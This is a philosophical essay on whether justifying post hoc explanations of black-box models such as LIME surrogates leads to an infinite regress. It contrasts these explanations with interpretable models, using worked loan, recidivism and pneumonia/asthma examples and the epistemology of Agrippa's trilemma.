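# Does justifying explanations of black-box models lead to a regress?

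## Black-box models, interpretable models and the reasons they give

Machine-learning models now help banks decide who gets a loan and courts decide who gets bail. Many of them are black-box models, which means the people who use them cannot follow how they get from input to output. Researchers in explainable AI try to give those people reasons for the output, usually by running a second program that examines the model and produces an account of what it did. That account can be wrong. A user who wants grounds for trusting it may turn to another program or test, but then needs grounds for trusting that one too, and philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether such a regress can end. An interpretable model seems to avoid the regress because a person can read its computation directly.

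### Models and explanations

A model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to understand, as deep neural networks tend to be, or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives COMPAS as an example of the second kind. COMPAS is a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand the model if the company published it.

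The clearest interpretable models are short. Rudin gives an example with three rules, which the CORELS learning algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A judge can apply these rules in her head. A 22-year-old man with two prior offences is too old for the first rule but fits the second, so the model predicts an arrest based only on his age and prior offences.

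*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model of this kind simulatable, meaning that a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output. It concedes that interpretability remains ill-defined, and this problem affects its own terms. It uses "algorithmic transparency" for a model whose path from input to output is visible, whereas *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) used the phrase for the transparency of the training algorithm. A model's size matters too. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that nobody can comprehend a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if every weight can be inspected.

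A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after training, that accounts for a model's output. A counterfactual explanation, for example, gives a change to the input that would have reversed the decision ("with $200 more income you would have qualified"), and a saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) find it ironic that the field responds to the complexity of black boxes by adding another technical layer, which leaves two systems to understand.

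Many explanation methods use a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes empirical surrogates, which have to match the black box only on a finite set of cases, from surrogates that match it everywhere in some domain. Most surrogates in use are empirical. Testers usually check a surrogate by its agreement rate, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the black box. A local surrogate imitates the black box only near one case, so testers count agreement only near that case.

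*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, calls this comparison of outputs "output faithfulness". The name is unfortunate because a refused applicant cares about faithfulness in another sense, the degree to which an explanation states what the model's output depended on. Two models can give the same outputs while depending on different things.

### How LIME explains one prediction

The standard local surrogate is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced in 2016. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) still count it among the most widely adopted techniques in the field. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only the black box's outputs, not its internals.

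LIME explains the output of a black box $f$ for a single case $x$. It begins by rewriting $x$ as a list $x'$ of ones and zeros that a person can understand, with one entry per word for a text or one per patch of similar pixels for an image. The model itself may work on something far less readable. LIME then perturbs the case by producing thousands of copies with randomly chosen entries switched off, which deletes words or greys out patches. Numbers in a table have no natural "off" value. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how, for tables, the default software divides each column into four ranges and draws a new value for every column, independently of the other columns.

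Next LIME queries the model: it runs $f$ on each altered copy $z$ and records the output $f(z)$. Copies that resemble the original should count for more, so each one gets a weight

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. A copy identical to $x$ has weight 1 and a very distant one has a weight close to 0.

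LIME now fits a linear model $g$ to these weighted samples, choosing its coefficients to make

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible, with $z'$ the readable version of $z$. To keep $g$ short, it allows only $K$ features. A regression technique called the Lasso, which pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, picks the $K$ survivors, and ordinary weighted least squares then sets their coefficients. Those coefficients are the explanation. In the example that Ribeiro and colleagues give, a model predicts that a patient has flu; LIME returns "sneeze" and "headache" with positive weights and "no fatigue" with a negative one, and a doctor can compare the list with what she knows about flu.

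Garreau and von Luxburg proved two results suggesting that the list tracks what $f$ used, at least for the default version on continuous data with many samples. A feature that $f$ ignores gets weight zero, apart from sampling noise, and if $f$ is linear, the weights are proportional to its coefficients. They also found behaviour that should worry users. The sign of a weight can flip as the kernel width changes, so the same fact about the same case counts for the decision at one width and against it at another. In one of their demonstrations, moving from four ranges per column to five drove every weight in the list for a linear model close to zero.

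### A loan model and its surrogate

A surrogate model can match a hidden model's outputs without matching its reasons. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants, 500 from postcode A and 500 from postcode B. Its hidden model $f$ approves everyone from A and refuses everyone from B. A surrogate $g$ approves everyone with a high income and refuses everyone with a low one.

| Applicants | Number | Hidden model $f$ (postcode) | Surrogate $g$ (income) |
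|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode A, high income | 450 | approve | approve |
| Postcode A, low income | 50 | approve | refuse |
| Postcode B, high income | 50 | refuse | approve |
| Postcode B, low income | 450 | refuse | refuse |

$f$ and the surrogate $g$ agree on 900 of the 1,000 applicants, or 90 percent, yet income played no part in any of $f$'s decisions. For each of the 450 low earners in postcode B, $g$ correctly predicts a refusal and gives "low income" as the reason, but $f$ would have refused them even if they had earned more. Rudin remarks that an explanation model with 90 percent agreement is wrong a tenth of the time. That is correct for $g$'s outputs, but its reasons are wrong far more often.

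LIME would not produce such a surrogate here. For an applicant from postcode A with a high income, switching postcode and income independently gives four combinations. $f$ approves applicants from postcode A and refuses those from postcode B, whatever their income. The linear model that fits all four combinations perfectly gives postcode a weight of 1 and income a weight of 0. Because the fit is perfect, LIME's closeness weights make no difference, and LIME correctly identifies postcode as the feature $f$ uses.

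An analyst could arrive at the surrogate $g$ by fitting a model to the real applicants and leaving postcode off the list of permitted reasons, perhaps because nobody thought of it. Among the real applicants, $f$ approves 90 percent of high earners and 10 percent of low earners, so a regression on income alone gives income a large weight of 0.8. If the analyst had included both columns, the fit would have selected a postcode rule, which matches all 1,000 decisions. An omission like this is easy to notice in a table with two columns but harder to notice in real data, which can have hundreds of correlated columns.

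Rudin has published a similar example about race. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but do not use race explicitly. In the data she has worked with, both age and criminal history correlate with race. A surrogate could therefore match such a model's outputs fairly well with a rule like "predicted to be arrested because they are black", yet completely misdescribe how the model computes them. She thinks something similar happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She claims only that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond these correlations. Because the model is secret, she cannot show that it does not.

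The gap also appears in language models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined open language models as stand-ins for closed ones and found that models can agree in their predictions while disagreeing in attribution, meaning which parts of the input mattered.

### Faithful, reliable, and for good reasons

Somebody who asks the bank "is this explanation any good?" may be asking about any of three claims. The faithfulness claim is that the model used the considerations the explanation cites. The reliability claim is that the model's outputs are mostly right. The good-reason claim is that the considerations the model used are good grounds for the decision. Martens and colleagues come close to this distinction when they observe that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy".

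Evidence for the faithfulness claim has to bear on the model itself. The simplest test of the loan model is to change an applicant's income, leave the postcode alone, and see whether the output changes. It never does, which refutes $g$'s explanation, something the 900 matching outputs did not do. Where testers can read the model, they can also check an explanation against the features the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten features for any one review, and LIME recovered over 90 percent of the features the classifiers had used. They could check this because they had chosen interpretable models.

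Assessing the reliability claim requires data on outcomes, which the table of applicants lacks. Suppose every high earner would repay and every low earner would default. Then $f$ decides correctly in 900 of 1,000 cases and $g$ in all of them, so the unfaithful surrogate is the better guide to who repays. If half of each group would repay instead, $f$ is right in only 500 cases. The model works the same way in both scenarios, so any account of what it used is equally faithful in both.

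A surrogate can also match a model closely without being as accurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted surrogates to regression networks. Several matched their network closely but predicted the data worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data. The network's advantage apparently lay in the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate missed.

To justify the good-reason claim, a user needs knowledge of the subject and, in lending, some law and ethics as well. In the world where income determines repayment, postcode predicts repayment well only because high earners happen to cluster in A, and the 50 high earners in B are refused loans because of their neighbours. If people moved house until incomes were evenly spread, the accuracy of $f$ would fall from 90 percent to 50 percent with no change to its code.

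A real classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" had a similar problem. It was right on 94 percent of held-out posts, but LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried the classifier on web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy dropped to 57.3 percent. LIME listed the words, but readers recognized the problem because they already knew that "Posting" is a poor basis for judging someone's religion.

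In *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) reviewed fifteen surveys and classed performance as a criterion for the quality of the model and fidelity as a criterion for the quality of the explanation. None of their eleven criteria covers the good-reason claim. The closest is fairness, which requires that predictions not discriminate against protected groups, but a model can meet that criterion while relying on the word "Posting".

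### Justification and the ancient trilemma

A user can believe any of these claims and be right by luck. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *The Regress Problem*, describe someone whose phobia makes them believe there is a venomous snake under the bed. Unknown to anybody in the house, a snake has escaped from the zoo and is lying there. The belief is true but unjustified. On their account, it would be justified if it rested on good reasons.

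Now let a neighbour knock and report the escape. That is a reason, provided the neighbour is to be believed, and he has a text message from the police. The police had the news from the zoo's director, and she had it from the curator of the reptile house. Each report supports the one before it only if it has support of its own. Writing $q$ for the belief about the snake and $A_1, A_2, A_3$ for the successive reasons, Atkinson and Peijnenburg draw the chain as

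$$q \leftarrow A_1 \leftarrow A_2 \leftarrow A_3 \leftarrow \dots$$

The ancient sceptics held that such a chain of reasons can only go on forever, circle back or stop at something unsupported. This is called Agrippa's trilemma, after a Greek philosopher who probably lived in the first century AD. If the chain goes on forever, even an immortal could never reach the source of the justification. If it circles back, the belief is used to support itself. If it stops, the sceptic will ask why it stops there and not somewhere else. Any answer is a further reason, so the chain has not stopped, and if there is no answer, the stopping place is arbitrary.

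Sextus Empiricus, the physician whose writings preserve these arguments, concluded that one should suspend judgement, though people could still act on appearances and custom. Centuries earlier, Aristotle had considered much the same options but concluded that some starting points need no demonstration. The regress argument about black boxes replaces the neighbour with an explanation method, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) already raised the question of when LIME's explanations can be trusted.

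How much the trilemma threatens a believer depends on whether she must be able to access her reasons. Internalism holds that only factors internal to a person determine what she has justification to believe. In its most familiar form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes it, these are factors she can access by reflection. A rival form counts all her mental states, whether or not she can access them. On both forms, two people who are internally alike have justification for exactly the same beliefs.

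Externalists deny this. They hold that something outside the believer's perspective, such as a reliable connection between her belief and the facts, can determine whether her belief is justified, even if she is unaware of it. Reliabilism, a form of externalism, offers one answer to the regress.

The philosopher Laurence BonJour argued against externalism using the example of Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his own power. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is obviously unjustified. Some externalists reply that it is justified, and others add an internal condition that Norman fails to meet.

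The same difficulty arises in a more ordinary case. Two loan officers at different banks each read on their screens that the model refused an applicant because of her postcode, and neither knows anything about the software that produced this explanation. One bank's software reliably reports why its model made a decision, while the other's prints a plausible factor whatever the model did. An internalist must say that the two officers are equally justified in believing the explanation. An externalist can say that only the officer with the reliable software is justified, even though neither officer could tell the applicant why the explanation should be believed.

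## The regress argument step by step

Set out in full, the argument against explained black boxes has five premises:

1. An explanation gives a user a reason only if the user is justified in believing that it is faithful.
2. A post hoc explanation does not itself supply that justification.
3. Only a further method or explanation can supply it, and that one needs justifying in turn.
4. The reasons an interpretable model shows are its own computation, so they need no further justification.
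5. An endless chain of justifiers justifies nothing.

The conclusion is that only interpretable models give their users justified reasons, so people should deploy interpretable models.

This reconstruction draws on writers with different aims. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue for something close to premise 3 but reject the conclusion.

Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 together imply that explained black boxes don't give anybody justified reasons. Premise 4 exempts interpretable models, and without it the argument would show that no model does. The conclusion also contains a practical claim that none of the premises supports, since a hospital might prefer an accurate black box even if nobody can justify its reasons. The premises exclude a chain of justification that stops and one that never ends, but not a circle, which is the third option in the ancient trilemma.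 Testers could use each of two explanation methods to justify the other, so anyone who defends the argument has to exclude circles as well.

### What supports each premise

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) holds that an explanation is trustworthy only if it reflects the processes behind the model's prediction. Premise 1 also requires the user to be justified in believing that it does. One of the two loan officers uses software that prints a plausible factor regardless of what the model did. Sometimes that factor will be the true one. Her explanation is then faithful by luck, and she is no more justified than the person whose phobia happened to produce a true belief about the snake.

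A justified explanation gives the user a reason to believe something about the model. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) distinguish the link between an explanation and the model from the link between the model and the phenomenon it predicts. They argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model would not show that the phenomenon works as the model does, because a model can predict outcomes from correlations that have nothing to do with what causes those outcomes. So a loan officer with a justified explanation knows that the model refused an applicant because of her postcode, but does not yet know whether living there makes people less likely to repay.

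Premise 2 is based on the observation that neither loan officer could tell from the sentence on the screen whether to believe it. A confidence score beside it would not help, because the same software would produce the score.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states the premise at about the right strength: post hoc methods can succeed, but standard practice does not guarantee it, because standard training optimises a model for prediction and does not tie any explanatory variables to its output. Critics sometimes go further and claim that any match between an explanation and the black box's reasoning is a matter of chance. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports this claim as part of the critics' case, which it then answers. The claim is too strong, because LIME reliably gives no weight to features the model ignores under the conditions that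 Garreau and von Luxburg studied. But a user learns this from their proof, since the list of weights on the screen looks the same whether or not the conditions hold.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, build premise 2 into their definition of a black box. They argue that the second model in a post hoc explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because a model with a completely faithful explanation would no longer be a black box. This makes the premise hard to deny, but only because of how they define the term.

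Premise 3 claims that the justification has to come from a further method and that this method needs justifying too. *How can we trust opaque systems?* illustrates the second claim. Testers can check an explanation by seeing whether other methods produce the same one, but the paper requires them to establish the robustness of each method first, because all of the methods might agree on a wrong explanation.

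Oh and Jin describe another check that relies on an untested assumption. Testers sometimes compare the features in an explanation with those that human experts have marked as relevant. This confirms the explanation only if the model already relies on the features the experts marked. In *The Explanation Game*, Watson and Floridi recall a farm-animal image classifier trained on photos in which every horse picture, and no other, had a small watermark. The classifier learned the watermark and mislabelled every horse in a later test. If testers had judged its explanations by whether they highlighted the horse, they would have rejected a faithful explanation and could have accepted an unfaithful one.

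The eScience Center blog post *Let us simplify before we try to explain* (2019) gives an early, informal version of the infinite series. It predicts that researchers will need metrics to compare explanation methods and that different methods will work best on different problems. Users will then have to explain their choice of method, which will require models that explain the explanation models, and so on forever. The author immediately admits to exaggerating.

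Premise 4 comes from Rudin, who holds that interpretable models provide their own explanations and that these are faithful to what the model computes. A judge who applies the three-rule model to the 22-year-old with two prior offences follows the steps that produced the prediction, so she has no second model to compare with the first.

Other critics of post hoc methods reach a similar conclusion without using a regress argument. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that a list of influential features does not show whether a prediction is consistent with domain knowledge or respects any norms. It proposes building structured, inspectable reasoning into a system from the start. The objection concerns the good-reason claim, and it would still apply even if every post hoc explanation were known to be faithful.

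Premise 5 is the sceptics' view of infinite chains. According to an EPFL reference page, the German philosopher Hans Albert gave the trilemma its modern name in 1968, after Baron Munchausen, who pulled himself and his horse out of a swamp by his own hair. Karl Popper proposed accepting that nobody can solve it and carrying on by conjecture and criticism. The trilemma in this form applies to all knowledge, so it is also a problem for defenders of interpretable models. A sceptic can ask the judge how she knows that she has read the rules correctly, or that the court's software runs the rules on the page. Premise 4 works only if there is a principled place to stop asking.

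### Durán and Jongsma's displacement argument

Durán and Jongsma ask why physicians should follow the diagnosis of a model they cannot examine. One answer is to make the model transparent. They define this as using a second algorithm, an "interpretable predictor", to show which variables and relations inside the model are responsible for its output.

Let $A$ be the black box and $P$ the predictor. $P$ consists of procedures $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$. Each describes specific relations among $A$'s variables and functions and is supposed to entail $A$'s results. If $A$ classifies skin cancers, the procedures might relate the size, shape and colour of a mole to outputs such as "melanoma".

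Suppose $S$ trusts $A$ because of $P$. $S$ then needs a reason to believe that any $p_i$ entails $A$'s output. $S$ has an appealing picture, perhaps a heatmap or a decision tree, and believes that it represents the inner workings of $A$. That belief needs support, because $P$ might group cases in a biased way or ignore variables that matter without $S$ knowing. Durán and Jongsma conclude that $S$ is justified in believing $A$ transparent only if somebody shows that $P$ is transparent too. They similarly object that audits that examine an algorithm's functions without surveying its code move the problem to a higher level of analysis.

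They infer that trust should not rest on transparency. Under their position, called computational reliabilism, physicians can instead trust a black box whose reliability they can establish from outside. The paper is unclear about whether this position requires transparency. Its abstract says it does not, but a later passage calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable.

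They also use the displacement argument against the proposal to replace black boxes with more transparent models, but it does not apply there. By their definition, transparency comes from a second algorithm, and a three-rule model has none, so there is no $P$ for the question to move to. Separately, they reply to Rudin that building interpretable algorithms may defeat the purpose of having AI at all. That objection concerns how useful such models would be and does not affect premise 4.

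### Rudin's two models

Rudin starts from much the same observation but argues for interpretable models. When a black box that may be flawed comes with an explanation, someone has to troubleshoot two models. Suppose the bank's screen gives low income as the reason for refusing an applicant, but the loan officer can see from the payslips that the applicant's income is high. Either the model received the wrong figure or the explanation is wrong about the model, and the officer cannot tell which. If the bank used a published rule list instead, the officer could apply the rules to the payslips herself.

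This argument doesn't depend on an infinite series, because two models are harder to check than one whether or not checking the second requires a third. A user who rejects premise 3 because they think chains of justification can end still has to check the extra model.

Rudin then makes a stronger but less secure claim. She argues that if a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, one cannot trust the explanations, and therefore cannot trust the black box either. This inference fails for the loan model $f$. Where income determines repayment, the bank could establish $f$'s 90 percent accuracy from repayment records without any explanation, and a bad explanation would not lower that figure. Distrust of the explanation carries over to the black box only if the user trusted the black box because of the explanation.

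Durán and Jongsma disagree with Rudin at this point. All three doubt that an unverified second model can justify trust in the first, but Durán and Jongsma think that a record of reliability can, at least enough to justify believing the output. They add that a physician needs more than a justified belief before acting. Rudin wants people who make high-stakes decisions to be able to see how the model reached its output, partly because they often have to combine it with information the model lacks. For example, she suspects many judges do not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

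### Two ways an explainer can be opaque

An explainer can be called "opaque" because a user cannot follow its workings or because she cannot tell whether its output matches what the black box did. Anyone can follow the income rule of the loan surrogate $g$, but its 900 matching decisions did not show that $f$ ignores income. Similarly, a user can read every coefficient of any linear surrogate without learning whether the black box used those features.

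Testers can also check an explainer whose workings are hidden. In his Oxford thesis, *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, Watson (2021) considers an analyst who suspects that a model encodes race through postcode and trains a second model to estimate the dependency. Watson sees no obvious need for anybody to understand the second model, so long as its prediction error is minimal. The analyst can measure that error by comparing the second model's estimates with recorded data.

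Durán and Jongsma's argument conflates these two kinds of opacity. Biased clusters and ignored variables are failures of $P$ to match $A$, so they concern the relation between $P$ and $A$. Yet Durán and Jongsma demand that $P$ be shown to be transparent, which sounds like a demand about $P$'s workings. If $P$ is a decision tree, $S$ can already follow it from top to bottom and still not know whether it represents $A$.

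In practice, reducing one kind of opacity can increase the other. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) surveys surrogates that stand in for computer simulations. A simple surrogate may misrepresent a strongly nonlinear original. Engineers therefore often choose a more flexible one, such as a neural network, which matches the original more closely but is hard to understand without further processing, so the surrogate needs explaining too.

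### Alice, Bob and the regress of explanation

If an explainer's own workings are hidden, someone can ask for a second explainer to explain the first, and so on. Watson discusses this regress under the heading "Infinite Regress", as an objection to a framework he first developed with Floridi. In their explanation game, Alice wants to know why a model $f$ made some prediction, and Bob tries to tell her. Alice says which alternative outcome interests her (for example, why $f$ classified a digit as a 7 and not a 1), how detailed an answer she wants and what she might do with it. Bob fits a simpler model $g$ to $f$. Alice asks what $g$ would predict if the inputs had been different, and uses the answers to form her own model $h$ of how $g$ behaves. The round ends when they score the explanation for accuracy, simplicity and relevance to her choices.

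The objection is that Alice and Bob together now form a new algorithm, which takes a case and uses $g$ to return $h$'s prediction. A second questioner, Alice₂, can ask Bob₂ to explain that algorithm. They then form a third algorithm, and the process could repeat indefinitely.

Watson replies that this ignores what each questioner wants. Every game ends at the right place for its own Alice, and other people commit no fallacy by treating the result as a new algorithm to investigate. After $t$ teams, the latest explanation is $t$ steps from $f$ and may look quite unlike it, as a message does at the end of a game of telephone, but the first game still ended at the right place for its Alice.

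This answers the regress of explanation well. Alice can understand $g$ without anyone explaining her understanding to a third party, and if $g$ is a short linear formula, she hardly needs Bob₂. The answer is much less helpful to someone who doubts that $g$ is faithful. Watson guarantees only that, under certain conditions, each game reaches an explanation that nobody can improve on one score without making it worse on another. He notes that such an explanation may still fall short of Alice's standards.

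Watson's own example of a refused loan shows the difficulty. Alice thinks it equally likely that the bank refused her because of her wealth or because of her race. Bob has two equally simple explanations, one naming wealth and the other race, and each disagrees with the bank's model in 25 percent of cases. Whichever one he gives her raises her confidence in that cause from 50 to 90 percent. In the example, the race explanation ranks higher because it would help her decide whether to sue. This shows that explanations should suit the person asking. But if Alice hears only about race, she ends the game 90 percent confident that race was the cause, and nothing in the game justifies being that confident in race rather than wealth.

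### One displaced question or an endless series

Doubt about the relation between $g$ and $f$ leads to a regress of justification. The user asks why $f$ refused the applicant, and the explanation from $g$ is low income. She asks whether $g$ is faithful to $f$, and a tester runs a test. She then asks whether the test measures faithfulness, and so on. Making $g$ easier to read does not shorten this chain, because none of the questions is about how $g$ works.

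Durán and Jongsma show that the first question leads to another. To establish an infinite regress, a defender of premise 3 must also show that every answer raises a new question of the same kind, and that no answer counts until the next question is settled. Their argument shows neither, so the series could end with an answer to the second question.

When a tester changes only an applicant's income and reruns $f$, the evidence comes from $f$ itself and involves no third model. The tester might have mistyped the new figure, but checking for that does not require another explanation method. A reliabilist might add that a reliable test justifies its result even if nobody has shown the test to be reliable, which would make premise 3 false.

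*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the relation as a problem of statistical estimation. An explanation $e$ should answer a range of causal queries about the system, drawn from a distribution $\mu$. For each query $q$, let $a(q)$ be the true answer, $S_e(q)$ the answer that $e$ gives and $D$ the size of the error. The risk of the explanation is its average error,

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\bigl[D\bigl(a(q),\, S_e(q)\bigr)\bigr].$$

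An interpretability method uses a finite number of answers to estimate which explanation has the lowest risk. If even the best explanation of the permitted kind has a high risk, more data will not help, and the tester has to allow other kinds of explanation.

For example, the loan surrogate $g$ has a different error rate on each of three sets of queries. When the queries are about what $f$ decides for applicants drawn from the bank's real pool, $g$ is wrong 10 percent of the time. When they cover the four combinations of postcode and income equally, $g$ is wrong 50 percent of the time, and so is every other rule that uses income alone, which suggests that a feature is missing. When the queries are about whether a change of income alone would change the decision, $g$ is wrong every time, because it always implies yes and $f$'s decision never changes.

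Somebody still has to choose the queries and defend the choice. How to defend it is a further question, as premise 3 implies, but the answer depends on what the user wants to know, and another explanation method would not supply it. An applicant who asks whether a higher income would have got her the loan needs the queries that change only income, and $g$ is useless to her despite its 90 percent agreement rate.

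## What a transparent structure justifies and what it leaves open

According to Premise 4, the reasons an interpretable model shows are its own computation, so they need no further justification. The reasons a short rule list shows are indeed its own computation. But this removes the need for further justification only for the claim that those reasons are faithful to the model, and only while the model is small enough for a person to work through.

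### Where the reason and the computation are the same thing

A user of the loan surrogate $g$ had to infer $f$'s reasons from $g$'s. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), which asks whether astrophysicists should demand explainable or interpretable models, describes a post hoc explanation as a "how-possibly" explanation because it gives one way the black box might work. The three-rule arrest list requires no such inference. The program evaluates the line "age 21 to 23 and two or three prior offences", and the judge reads out that same line as the reason, so a faithfulness test would have nothing to compare.

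Even so, a reader can infer too much from the stated reason. Consider a 19-year-old man with five prior offences. The model predicts an arrest under the first rule because he is a man aged 18 to 20. It would also predict an arrest for a 40-year-old with the same record, because the third rule covers anybody with more than three prior offences. The stated reason is exactly what the computation used, because the program stops at the first rule that fits. To find out what would have changed the prediction, the judge has to check the rest of the list, which takes a few seconds.

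The identity also holds only between the rules and the computation. A judge who cited the rules as evidence that they predict well would be arguing in a circle, as critics of internal evidence object. She still needs arrest records to show that the rules are reliable.

Afroogh and colleagues define an interpretable model more strictly, requiring its variables and mechanisms to also fit the essential scientific knowledge of the domain. This makes part of the good-reason claim true by definition, with the awkward result that a model anyone can read is not interpretable if one of its rules is medically wrong. A well-known model of pneumonia risk shows why it is better to keep interpretability separate from the good-reason claim.

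### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project in the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.) A rule-learning system was less accurate, but people could read its rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

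*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that the team asked the doctors about the pattern, and the doctors thought it was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so hospitals had probably admitted patients with asthma at once, some straight to intensive care. People with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner. The care worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

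Suppose 20 percent of asthmatic patients die if a hospital sends them home and 5 percent die if they go directly to intensive care. If all the asthmatic patients in the training data went directly to intensive care, their death rate would be 5 percent, well below the rate of about 11 percent for all patients in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues used. A model trained on these data would predict 5 percent, and the prediction would be accurate for held-out patients because they received the same care. If a hospital then sent asthmatic patients home because of their low predicted risk, their death rate would rise to 20 percent.

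The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but nobody knew what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had received aggressive care too, and the networks would recommend sending them home.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues fitted a new kind of readable model to data on 14,199 of these patients. It computes the probability of death $p$ from

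$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature, which a doctor can view as a graph, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of features. The model adds up their values. For example, the age curve contributes about −0.27 for a patient of 40 and +0.35 for one of 86. Leaving the paired terms aside, this difference of 0.62 multiplies the predicted odds of dying by about 1.9. The model had 56 terms and an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). It learned the asthma pattern again. It also lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which had gone unnoticed in the earlier project.

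The faithfulness claim is true of the asthma term, since the model does subtract from the score of a patient with asthma. The reliability claim holds for patients who receive the same care as patients in the data. But the term is a terrible reason to send somebody home. Caruana points out that the same term would be useful to an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will survive under the usual care when setting money aside. So the good-reason claim can be true for one user and false for another, even though the model and its stated reasons are identical.

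People who knew something about asthma saw the asthma term when they read the model. They explained it using knowledge of hospital admissions that was not in the model, and their explanation was itself a conjecture. Someone could check it against admission records, but a sceptic could then question those records. The chain of justification for the good-reason claim therefore continues well beyond the model, even though the chain for the faithfulness claim has ended.

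The same is true after a repair. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term from the finished model or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The redrawn term is as faithful as the old one, but if every asthmatic patient in the data received prompt care, nobody can estimate from the data how large the increase should be, so a doctor has to choose it and defend the choice. Caruana warns against removing the asthma column from the data, presumably because correlated columns such as wheezing would then absorb part of the pattern, where nobody would think to look for it.

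### Motivating and normative reasons

Philosophers of action distinguish between motivating and normative reasons, and the distinction fits this case. A motivating reason is the consideration that moved somebody to act, however bad it was. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the act. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. This motivating reason explains why he donated. But he could have asked his doctor for a test, which would have put nobody else at risk, so on balance he had more reason not to donate.

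Although a model has no motives, the considerations its computation uses play the same part as John's motivating reasons, in that they explain the output whether or not they support it. Transparency reveals these considerations without any inference, but it reveals nothing normative, such as whether they support the output. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, published algorithm for allocating donated organs that weighs all the right factors but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who reads the rule will trust the algorithm less. Seeing that the car is a bad reason takes no expertise, whereas judging the asthma term required knowing how hospitals treat asthma.

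Babic and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the distinction than Rudin does. They agree that post hoc methods promise motivating reasons and fail to supply them, and they support interpretable models where people can build them, though they doubt that this will work for images or text. But they think a patient low in the organ queue is owed a justification, meaning a moral case for the decision, which need not describe how the model reached it. They compare this to an appeals court, which asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not investigate what really moved her. In their view, people can trust a reliable model whose decisions are justifiable even if nobody understands it.

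This works only if people can find the bad decisions without knowing what the model used. They often can for an organ queue, by looking at who is placed where in it. In the pneumonia case, comparing predictions with recorded deaths would have revealed nothing wrong, and the harm would have appeared only after hospitals had sent asthmatic patients home. The readable model listed every factor an auditor might need to check. With a black box, she could have compared predictions for patients with and without asthma only if she had thought of asthma herself, and the same is true of chest pain, chronic lung disease and whatever else the model had picked up.

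The comparison with appeals also fits models less well than judges. A court reviews one decision at a time, whereas a hospital will apply the model to thousands of future patients. A model that reaches justifiable decisions from bad considerations may stop reaching them when circumstances change, as the hidden loan model $f$ would if high earners moved out of postcode A.

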